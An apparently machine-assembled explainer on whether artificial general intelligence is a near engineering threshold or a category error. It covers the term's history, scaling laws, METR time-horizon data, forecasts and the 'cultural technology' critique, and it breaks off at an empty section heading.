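# Is artificial general intelligence a threshold that engineering will soon cross, or a confusion of tools with the capacity they amplify?

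## What the two sides claim, and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an artificial system with broad cognitive ability at roughly the human level. Several companies say they aim to build one, and people who study the subject disagree about whether those companies are close, far off, or confused about what they are building.

One side claims that AGI is a definite level of ability, and that engineers will reach it within years if they keep enlarging and improving today's AI models. We call this the threshold view. The other side claims that these models are tools for storing, rearranging and passing on what people know, and that a better tool of this kind is no closer to general intelligence, whatever it scores on a test. We call this the category-error view.

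Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, talks about AI as if it were about to cross a threshold. At a 2026 conference covered in Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), he predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, and that by the end of 2027 people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed". For people who hold the category-error view, it doesn't matter whether his dates are right, because they think improving a tool does not turn it into the capacity it amplifies, just as printing faster does not make a press an author.

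### Possible, near, well formed

Much of the argument conflates three questions. The first is whether AGI is possible, that is, whether any artificial system could have such ability. The second is whether it is near. The third is whether the concept is well formed, that is, whether "AGI" refers to anything definite enough to be possible or near.

Joscha Bach, a veteran of the field, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet it would learn and reason better. Bach accepts the concept of AGI but denies that today's machines qualify. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the concept itself, so on her view the question of when AGI will arrive has no answer.

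Evidence that bears on one question may not bear on another. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". The failure of that forecast is a reason to distrust confident dates, but it does little to show that what Minsky predicted was incoherent. Similarly, rapidly rising test scores support a claim about the speed of progress, but they support a claim about AGI only for someone who already accepts that this progress leads to AGI.

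### A short history of the name

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper prepared for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud examined how self-replicating factories and advanced AI would affect the balance of power between states. He used the phrase for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can serve wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble the brain, as long as they could replace people in running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle.

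Hardly anyone picked up the phrase, and the field later got it from a second source. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin were working on a book about broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel said in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he dropped that title because narrow AI is real AI too. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

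Goertzel says in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he liked the name only moderately. He valued its echo of the "g factor", the single quantity that many psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But he had reservations about each of its three words, and these anticipate a good part of the later dispute. "Artificial" suggested a tool, and he wanted to build more than tools. He thought no real-world intelligence is totally general, though some are more general than others. He also thought nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics.

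The term AGI caught on as a protest by researchers who felt, after the chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, that their colleagues had settled for mastering one game at a time. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, described the term to Scientific American as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, remembers it as a pejorative because it implied that everyone outside the AGI camp was doing lesser work. She points out that some of that work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence.

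In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that committed the company to ensuring that AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered the news under a headline that ended "with real intelligence", using the word "real", which Goertzel had thought too provocative for a book cover.

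OpenAI has since used the term less often and more loosely. Its charter uses the abbreviation "AGI" twelve times; Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps the mission but uses the abbreviation only twice. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) summed up the change as less AGI and more attention to the question of power. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra that September, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that the term no longer had a contractual effect, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), who quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that AGI is now a marketing term. The launch materials contain no formal claim to have reached AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6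 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

Over these years, AGI has been defined in different ways. Gubrud's AGI can do essentially any industrial or military task that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous and better than people at most paid work. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, another OpenAI page, describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that outscored everyone on every written exam, but acted only when a person told it what to do next, might count as smarter than humans but would not be autonomous enough to meet the charter's definition. A system that did most office work brilliantly but could not run a mine would not meet Gubrud's definition.

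Definitions of AGI have also come to cover a narrower range of tasks but a higher level of ability. Mitchell observes that as machines kept struggling to handle objects, the common definitions dropped physical tasks, until AGI meant what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, or else consciousness. He insists on distinguishing range from level. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but, in his view, general.

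Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI by the choices behind them: whether to measure it by economic value, whether the system must act in the physical world, and whether it must work as a human mind does or only produce the same results. They argue that these choices express values and that no technical finding could settle them. In a follow-up, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) warn of an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same term without sharing a goal. They count eight notions of generality in machine learning alone, including the variety of tasks a system can do and how well it performs on data that was not used to train it.

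Specifying which AGI is meant and then asking the question again partly resolves this kind of ambiguity, but it would not correct a category mistake.

### Ryle's visitor

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known illustration of the idea in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A visitor to Oxford or Cambridge is shown the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the university is. His hosts have no other building to show him, because the university is the way all of these are organised. His mistake is to think of the university as one more item of the same type as the buildings. Ryle was criticising the picture of the mind as an extra thing inside the body, hidden behind what a person says and does.

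A critic who says the question is misframed has more to prove than one who says that no present model is an AGI. The second claim could be true today and false next year. Lists of current defects, such as invented facts or the need for large amounts of training data, have the same weakness, since engineers may remove the defects one by one. To show that the question is misframed, the critic has to say what kind of thing a large model is, what kind of thing a general intelligence is, and why no improvement in the first would ever turn it into the second. High test scores do not refute such an argument, but they make it harder to sustain, because the critic must then explain what the difference in kind is if it has so little effect on what the system does.

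Ryle's story can also count against the people who invoke it. Someone might watch a system prove theorems, repair software and answer questions about contract law, and then ask where the intelligence is. Ryle thought that words like "intelligent" mostly describe how people do things and do not refer to a separate inner source. On that account, the person asking looks a lot like the visitor. Defenders of the category-error view therefore need a positive account of the models as another sort of thing, not just a feeling that real understanding must lie somewhere behind the behaviour. The more careful defenders try to give one by comparing the models with print, markets and bureaucracies.

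### Models, abilities and tools

A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation controlled by billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training begins with the parameters set more or less at random. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word). The training program compares this prediction with the word that actually followed and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the network continues text well. Continuing a chemistry lesson well requires some knowledge of chemistry, so the parameters come to hold a good deal of information about the world. Further training rewards answers that people prefer and solutions that pass a check, such as programs that run correctly. Developers then usually stop adjusting the parameters and put the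 model into use. The model takes the user's text as input, produces a word, adds it to the text, and repeats. The model itself produces only text. The software around it, called a harness, acts on that text by running code, searching the web or saving notes, then returns the results to the model so it can try again. Scaling means adding computing power, data or parameters at any of these stages, including giving a finished model more computing time to work on a problem.

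Judging such a system requires distinguishing performance, which is what it does on given tasks under given conditions, from capacity, the underlying ability that performance is evidence of. Inferring capacity from performance is usually safe with people. A candidate who passes the bar exam can probably also read an unfamiliar contract, because learning to pass the exam usually develops that ability too. Mitchell told Scientific American that the inference is not safe for a machine, because its training data may have included the exam questions or close variants of them. A machine with the same score may therefore lack the other abilities that the score would indicate in a person.

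Scores can also understate what a model can do. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and goals of small game-like worlds without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions, which wipe the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9 per cent in a software harness that let it keep that reasoning. Business Standard stresses that the model was the same in both runs. The lower score understates what the model can do with a memory, though a reader who saw only the higher one might credit the model with something that the harness helped to supply.

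The remaining distinction is between an amplifier and a substitute. An amplifier multiplies an ability that its user supplies, as a lever multiplies a push but moves nothing without one. A substitute produces the result without the user supplying the ability, as an autopilot holds height and course while the pilot's hands are off the controls. Which label fits depends on the ability in question. A calculator substitutes for skill at long division, but it amplifies skill at accountancy, because it is of little use to someone who does not know which figures to divide or why. The question of whether a model is "just a tool" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ability the user is supposed to supply.

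Gubrud distinguished between amplifying people's abilities and replacing them in the paper that introduced the term "artificial general intelligence". Information technology, he wrote, "multiplies the capabilities" of engineers, planners and commanders, but "a general replacement for the human brain" was still missing. OpenAI has described AI in both ways. Its charter describes substitutes, systems that outperform people at their work, while Altman compares AI with steam engines and electricity and promises people "more capability and agency". The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports both that the company wants to make tools to help humans shape the future and that it plans an autonomous researcher.

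Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do on his own. An expert would describe an amplifier this way. But his account doesn't show what the same model does for a user without his training, which is harder to explain for anyone who holds that the ability always comes from the user.

### Four positions

Besides the two sides stated at the outset, some people think that general intelligence has already arrived, and others think that nothing has it. These four positions answer the three questions differently.

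| Position | Is AGI possible? | Is it near? | Is the concept well formed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | Yes | Yes, within years | Yes, as a level of ability |
| The models are tools | Left open | Not by scaling these models | Not when applied to these models |
| General intelligence has already arrived | Yes | It is here | Yes, if range and level stay separate |
| There is no general intelligence | No | The question lapses | No |

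Agüera y Arcas belongs in the third row. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of the time already qualified, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. Gopnik is in the last row. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that these abilities can conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, and for related reasons they are poor long-term planners. Her denial covers people as well as machines, so it goes further than the claim that the models are tools, but someone could hold both views.

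## The case that scaling will reach general intelligence soon

The argument that AGI is near rests on four claims, though its proponents seldom set them out step by step. The first is that a model's performance rises predictably with the resources its developers put into it. The second is that this rise covers many kinds of task. The third is that performance that is broad and strong enough counts as AGI. The fourth is that, on present trends, models will perform at that level within a few years. The conclusion depends on all four. A predictable rise in chess ratings alone would not bring AGI closer, and a rise across many tasks might level off before reaching AGI.

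### Altman, Aschenbrenner and Amodei

In *Three Observations* (2025), a short essay on the economics of AI, Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", meaning mainly computing power and data. If he is right, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so raising a budget from $100 million to $1 billion adds as much as raising it from $10 million to $100 million. Steady progress then needs spending that keeps multiplying. Altman expects investors to supply it because he thinks each further step in intelligence will be worth far more than the one before. He concedes that AGI is "a weakly defined term" and uses it to mean, roughly, a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields.

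Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, turned the idea into a dated forecast in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had roughly tripled each year, and that better algorithms had contributed about as much again by getting the same results from less computation. Together, these gains amounted to a factor of 30,000 to a million between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and Aschenbrenner compared the change in ability to that from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He expected a similar factor by the end of 2027. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", which meant letting a model write out its reasoning, use a computer, or keep notes so that it can apply abilities it already has. He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that models would do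 an AI researcher's job by 2027, and that believing this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he used it to mean a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can work on a task alone for days or weeks, as a good employee would. He thought such a model could come as early as 2026. OpenAI has a narrower goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its president, Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people looking back in a couple of years may date the creation of AGI to around September 2026, and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

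### What a scaling law predicts

Altman and Aschenbrenner both appeal to scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's error to the resources behind it. The best known comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this curve to the results:

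L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's average error in predicting the next fragment of text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of text fragments in the training data. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The other four letters are fitted constants. A and B set the size of the avoidable error, and the exponents a and b set how quickly it shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

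Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion fragments of training text, the formula gives an error of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or 1.937. Increasing both numbers tenfold takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the error to 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or 1.814. This halves the avoidable part of the error, the part above 1.69. The error falls predictably as computation grows, but each further reduction takes much more computation.

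The prediction is also about error in guessing text, and the formula cannot be used to work out whether a model with an error of 1.814 can prove a theorem that a model with an error of 1.937 could not. To connect error to skill, defenders of the argument rely on a second regularity, which is that scores on tests of skill also tend to rise smoothly once researchers choose a suitable way of plotting them. Aschenbrenner cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's success on coding problems followed a consistent trend over a millionfold range of computing power. He also cites MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. When its creators published it in 2021, the best models solved about 5 per cent, and the creators thought that enlarging models would be an impractical way to solve the rest. Within a year the best score was 50 per cent, and by 2024 it was over 90. The episode supports the claim that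 skill follows scale, but it also shows that people who knew the field well could not predict the size of the gain from the curve, and in this case they expected too little.

Under the same formula, if developers run out of text, D stops growing and the last term stops shrinking. In the example above, no number of additional parameters could then take the error below 1.853. Training repeatedly on the same text helps for a while, but by about the sixteenth pass it adds almost nothing. Because of this "data wall", Aschenbrenner allows "a very real chance things stall out". He also quotes Amodei's guess that it would not be a blocker because there are many ways round it. The main one so far has been reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. It has worked well so far, but Hoffmann's formula does not describe it, so the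 formula's regularity does not guarantee that gains from reinforcement learning will continue.

Another objection concerns the vertical axis of all these graphs. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, he thinks, people can often say which of two models is better but cannot say whether progress is exponential or slowing down. An essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus makes the same objection to Altman's phrase "linearly increasing intelligence", using the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness in unequal steps. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. The objection barely weakens the claim that models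 are getting better. It matters more for forecasts, which need a rate of change as well as a direction, and this is one reason forecasters have turned to a measure whose unit is time.

### Tasks measured in hours

The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which the model should succeed at a stated rate. METR's researchers time skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. They then run each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

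p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and s sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

In METR's table of January 2026, GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, had a 50 per cent horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, from August 2025, had one of 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In the spring METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks were too short to measure longer horizons reliably. METR has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the first results from the enlarged suite in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Relying on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in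 *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Suppose the level that matters is a month of full-time work, about 167 hours. Reaching it takes 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, or 2.1 from a 40-hour week. METR's January table gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Several later estimates are near four months.

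| If the horizon doubles every | Time from 16 hours to a working month | Time from 40 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 8 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 13 months |

METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so all six results fall between January 2027 and January 2028. The argument's best feature is that the date changes so little. Even the slowest rate, which someone who doubts the recent acceleration might prefer, delays it by only a year. If the trend holds, the calculation supports the claim that models will soon succeed half the time on month-long tasks of METR's kind. It has no bearing on whether the rise extends to other kinds of work, or on whether a system that did these month-long tasks would be an AGI.

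A single reading is much less certain than the table suggests. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a central estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, more than the distance from 16 hours to a working month. The suite had few very long tasks, and for many of these METR had only estimated the human time. Even so, Cotra took the result as evidence that she had been too cautious. In January 2026 she had expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed 40. A few weeks later, Opus 4.6 was already halfway to her central forecast, and the week-long figure from November is at the top of her range.

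### Half the time is not very often

Most employers would not keep someone who failed at half of what they attempted. In the version of METR's chart that the technology writer Ramez Naam reproduces in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 80 per cent reliability was about 4 hours, a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. Those two readings give a curve with s = 1. If the same curve held at higher reliability, the model would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person up to about ten minutes.

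Defenders reply, with good reason, that if the shape of the curve stays the same, the horizon doubles at the same pace at every level of reliability. Requiring 80 per cent success would then delay each milestone by two doublings, or six to thirteen months at METR's two rates. Requiring 99 per cent would delay it by one and a half to three and a half years. Half-reliable work can also be very useful where checking is easy, because the model can try again when a program fails its tests.

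Figures from real work are needed to tell whether the shape does stay the same, and companies have begun to publish them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its agents, which are models in a harness that lets them act over many steps, completed research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Succeeding on just under half of two-to-four-hour tasks is far short of succeeding on half of forty-hour tasks. At 80 per cent reliability, Naam puts the horizon at about nine minutes on Google's figures and sixteen on OpenAI's, even after adjusting OpenAI's upwards for tasks that were vague or impossible. Estimates derived from test scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more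 slowly between June and October than such estimates imply.

Part of that gap arises because METR's human times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and someone who knows a particular codebase might be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four. But even a factor of 33 is only five doublings, or a year and a half at the current rate, so the gap is a lasting problem for the threshold view only if the doublings slow down.

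OpenAI's own figures on growth are mixed. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than the 23 per cent they had managed on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. In October, their success rate fell by about eleven percentage points when the length of a task doubled. If it fell by the same amount with one more doubling, they would have reached 23 per cent on eight-to-sixteen-hour tasks in October. That would be two doublings in seven months, close to METR's pace. The agents seem to be improving quickly at completing long tasks some of the time, but slowly at completing short ones reliably. This is a rough inference from four percentages, and the mix of tasks may have shifted, because researchers hand over different work as the agents improve. But it suggests that the required success rate matters more than the fixed curve implies, and that an optimist who looks at 25 per cent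 success and a sceptic who looks at 80 per cent can both describe the same agents correctly.

### How broad the rise is

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the main attempt to track AI progress across many kinds of task. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into one score, which is about 126 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. Whether one general ability lies behind those results is a separate question. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. By a rule of thumb that Naam reports, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon on METR's tasks. At 14 points a year, that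 means a doubling every 4.3 months, so the index and METR's time horizon roughly agree.

Models have improved even faster in single subjects. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI published in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because in the interim Epoch AI found errors in 42 per cent of the problems across FrontierMath and issued a corrected set, but corrections could not plausibly explain a rise that large.

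A computer can check a proof or run a program, though, so developers can use reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics and programming, and testers can easily score the models' work. The subjects in which models improve fastest therefore overlap with those that are easiest to test, and an index built from tests will tend to overstate how broad the improvement is.

METR tried to correct for this in November by including work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one exercise in which models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the exercises, said the shortfall did not surprise him. Even within AI research, OpenAI's agents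 succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code used to serve a finished model to users.

Users of the newest models describe a similar unevenness. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". Zvi Mowshowitz, who collects users' reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

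This evidence is consistent with a broad rise in ability. Models improved at most kinds of work that anyone measured, and a person who was excellent at mathematics but poor at reading a client's wishes would still count as generally intelligent. It is unclear whether judgment trails subjects with checkable answers by a year or two, which would only delay general intelligence, or improves so slowly because no one has found a way to train it. METR's judgment exercises are too new to show a trend.

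### How soon, according to whom

Forecasts for AGI shortened sharply in November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, though the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the well-known 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, responded that it "seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). By an intelligence explosion he means a rapid process in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz is more guarded, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* he gives a somewhat less than even chance that some system will be able to fully automate AI research by the end of 2027.

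Other forecasters expect AGI decades later. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Much of the difference comes from the institute's definition, which requires a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that did an AI researcher's whole job would count as AGI for Aschenbrenner, but it could still fail to meet the institute's definition if it were a mediocre diplomat or family therapist. The survey also took place before GPT-6 Astra appeared, and the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

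The definition probably doesn't explain all of the twenty-odd years between the forecasts. Someone who expected machines to take over AI research in 2027, and then to speed up everything else, would hardly expect automating the last office job to take until 2050. The slower forecasters must also doubt that the trend will continue, or that success on tests carries over to work.

Aschenbrenner himself gives a reason for such doubt. The growth he describes draws on sources that run out. Companies can raise spending on a model from millions to hundreds of billions only once, and designers can specialise chips for AI only once. He therefore expects progress to slow greatly after the early 2030s, and says that AGI may be a long way off if the present expansion does not produce it within five to ten years. On this reasoning, a straight line on the graph is good evidence only for the near future,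 so the argument depends on AGI being reachable with the scaling that developers can still afford.

### Whether any score deserves the name

The remaining claim is that broad enough performance is AGI. Altman, Aschenbrenner and Amodei all build it into their definitions. Altman requires human-level work on complex problems in many fields, Aschenbrenner requires the ability to do a researcher's whole job, and Amodei requires better work than a Nobel laureate's on tasks that take days or weeks. If AGI just means a system that does such things, the claim is true by definition and needs no evidence. But then a critic can accept the claim and still say that the models are tools, since a tool might do all of these things.

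Defenders reply that the name is unimportant because the consequences depend on what a system does. Aschenbrenner says that once models can automate AI research, "that's enough", even if robots lag behind and regulators keep machines out of medicine and law for years. Workers replaced by a model lose their jobs whether or not it has general intelligence, and a cyberattack harms its victims either way. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people share METR's chart with a similar thought in mind, that models may soon replace a large part of the office workforce, whatever anyone calls them.

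This is hard to answer as an argument for taking the trend seriously, but it depends on the model being a substitute, and the evidence on that is still mixed. When OpenAI surveyed 101 of its research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of the team's headcount for three months to keep the best coding agents, which suggests that the agents do a great deal of work. Yet iXBT reports that OpenAI specialists attributed the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor mostly to people. One of them thought he was still better than the models at knowing which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure how long that would last.

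The reply also covers only the tasks that a system has done. People who call a system generally intelligent usually expect it to cope with new jobs too, including ones that nobody has thought to test. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) warned that this expectation could be unsafe, because the models of that time had impressive test scores but could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. Later models do far more, but expecting them to succeed at untried tasks still means inferring capacity from performance. How far anyone should trust that inference depends partly on what kind of thing a large model is.

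## The case that AI models are tools that organise and extend human knowledge

The best-known argument that large models are tools appears in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025 by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and call the debate about whether the models are intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived".

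Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, uses "cultural technology" to mean a technology that changes how people pass culture from one generation to the next, as writing, printing and sound recording did. This is narrower than the loose sense in which every technology is cultural because people hand it on. A social technology coordinates what many people know and do, as a market or a bureaucracy does. The steam engine transformed society but is neither, so on this view Altman is wrong to compare AI with steam engines, even though his comparison also treats AI as a tool. Calling AI a cultural or social technology does not make it unimportant, and Farrell and colleagues think large models might come to matter as much as print did.

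### The argument step by step

Set out in order, the argument of the *Science* paper runs as follows:

1. Cultural and social technologies store, pass on and reorganise what people have found out.
2. They depend on agents to do the finding out. Agents perceive a changing world and act on it, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and form new goals.
3. Large models store, pass on and reorganise what people have found out.
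4. Large models do not do what agents do.
5. Scaling adds data and computing power to the present design, which makes it better at storing, passing on and reorganising but does not supply what agents do.

It follows that scaling will produce a better cultural technology and will not produce an agent.

The argument needs agents because, as Farrell and colleagues put it, "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." Suppose every farmer in a valley decides when to sow by copying a neighbour. The copying is useful as long as somebody is watching the soil and the weather. If nobody is, the date they copy has nothing to do with when spring arrives.

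Shalizi explains how a large language model passes on human knowledge. Most prompts are new, so the training text seldom contains an exact match for the model to continue. Instead, the model treats different-looking passages as similar and pools what followed them, which statisticians call smoothing. For example, it can write a sensible letter applying for a job at an aquarium because it can pool thousands of applications to other employers with what people have written about aquariums.

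On this account, the user is dealing with all those earlier applicants, and the software connects them much as a library's card catalogue connects a reader with authors. Researchers with access to a model and its training data can trace part of this connection by estimating how much each training text contributed to a given answer. Shalizi thinks worrying that such a system will grow into an uncontrollable AGI makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

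The claim that models are not agents has less support. Farrell and colleagues say that models hallucinate, or fluently produce false statements, because they have no conception of truth and falsity. But Farrell and colleagues also mention practical steps that reduce hallucinations, and a defect that engineers can reduce is weak evidence that models differ in kind from agents.

The paper states that large models are fundamentally different from agents and that scaling won't change this. The claim about scaling has the least support. It would follow if agency needed something that predicting text never draws on. But models learned a good deal of chemistry because it helps them predict how a chemistry lesson continues, and they might learn in the same way how an experimenter revises a hypothesis. Finding out whether they have requires evidence, not just a definition of cultural technology.

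### What a price leaves out

Farrell and colleagues call large models "lossy", a computing term for compression that permanently discards some of the original. Their main comparison, taken from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is with market prices. Suppose frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee harvest. The price of coffee rises, and a café owner in Oslo orders less of it without hearing about the frost. The price compresses harvests, freight rates and the tastes of millions of drinkers into one number, which lets people who will never meet adjust to one another. But the café owner can't work back from the number to its causes, since a dock strike or a new fashion for espresso could have raised it just as much. The price also omits costs that nobody in the market pays, such as the harm from carbon emissions.

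A large model compresses text in a comparable way. The model in the earlier scaling example had twenty fragments of training text for each parameter, so it had to keep patterns and drop most of the details. People can use those patterns to turn ornate prose into plain language or to translate between the jargons of two branches of the armed forces.

Farrell and Shalizi illustrate both the gain and the loss in a May 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants began sorting grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting it. The owners of the grain elevators then learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a higher grade. They profited at the expense of the farmers who had sold to them, who struggled to explain how a technical-looking system was being used to cheat them.

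The losses in a large model are also uneven. Developers train it to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations to get better ones in common situations. The model is therefore most likely to make mistakes in unusual or new cases, and its output may not show that a case is unusual or new.

But lossiness cannot be what separates tools from minds. Farrell and Shalizi themselves point out that no organism grasps its surroundings in full detail. Macaques exchange signals of submission that summarise who would beat whom in a fight, so they don't have to remember every encounter. If a macaque can be an agent with such a rough picture of its troop, being lossy doesn't disqualify a model, and the argument has to rest on what agents do that models don't.

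### A category error, and a concession

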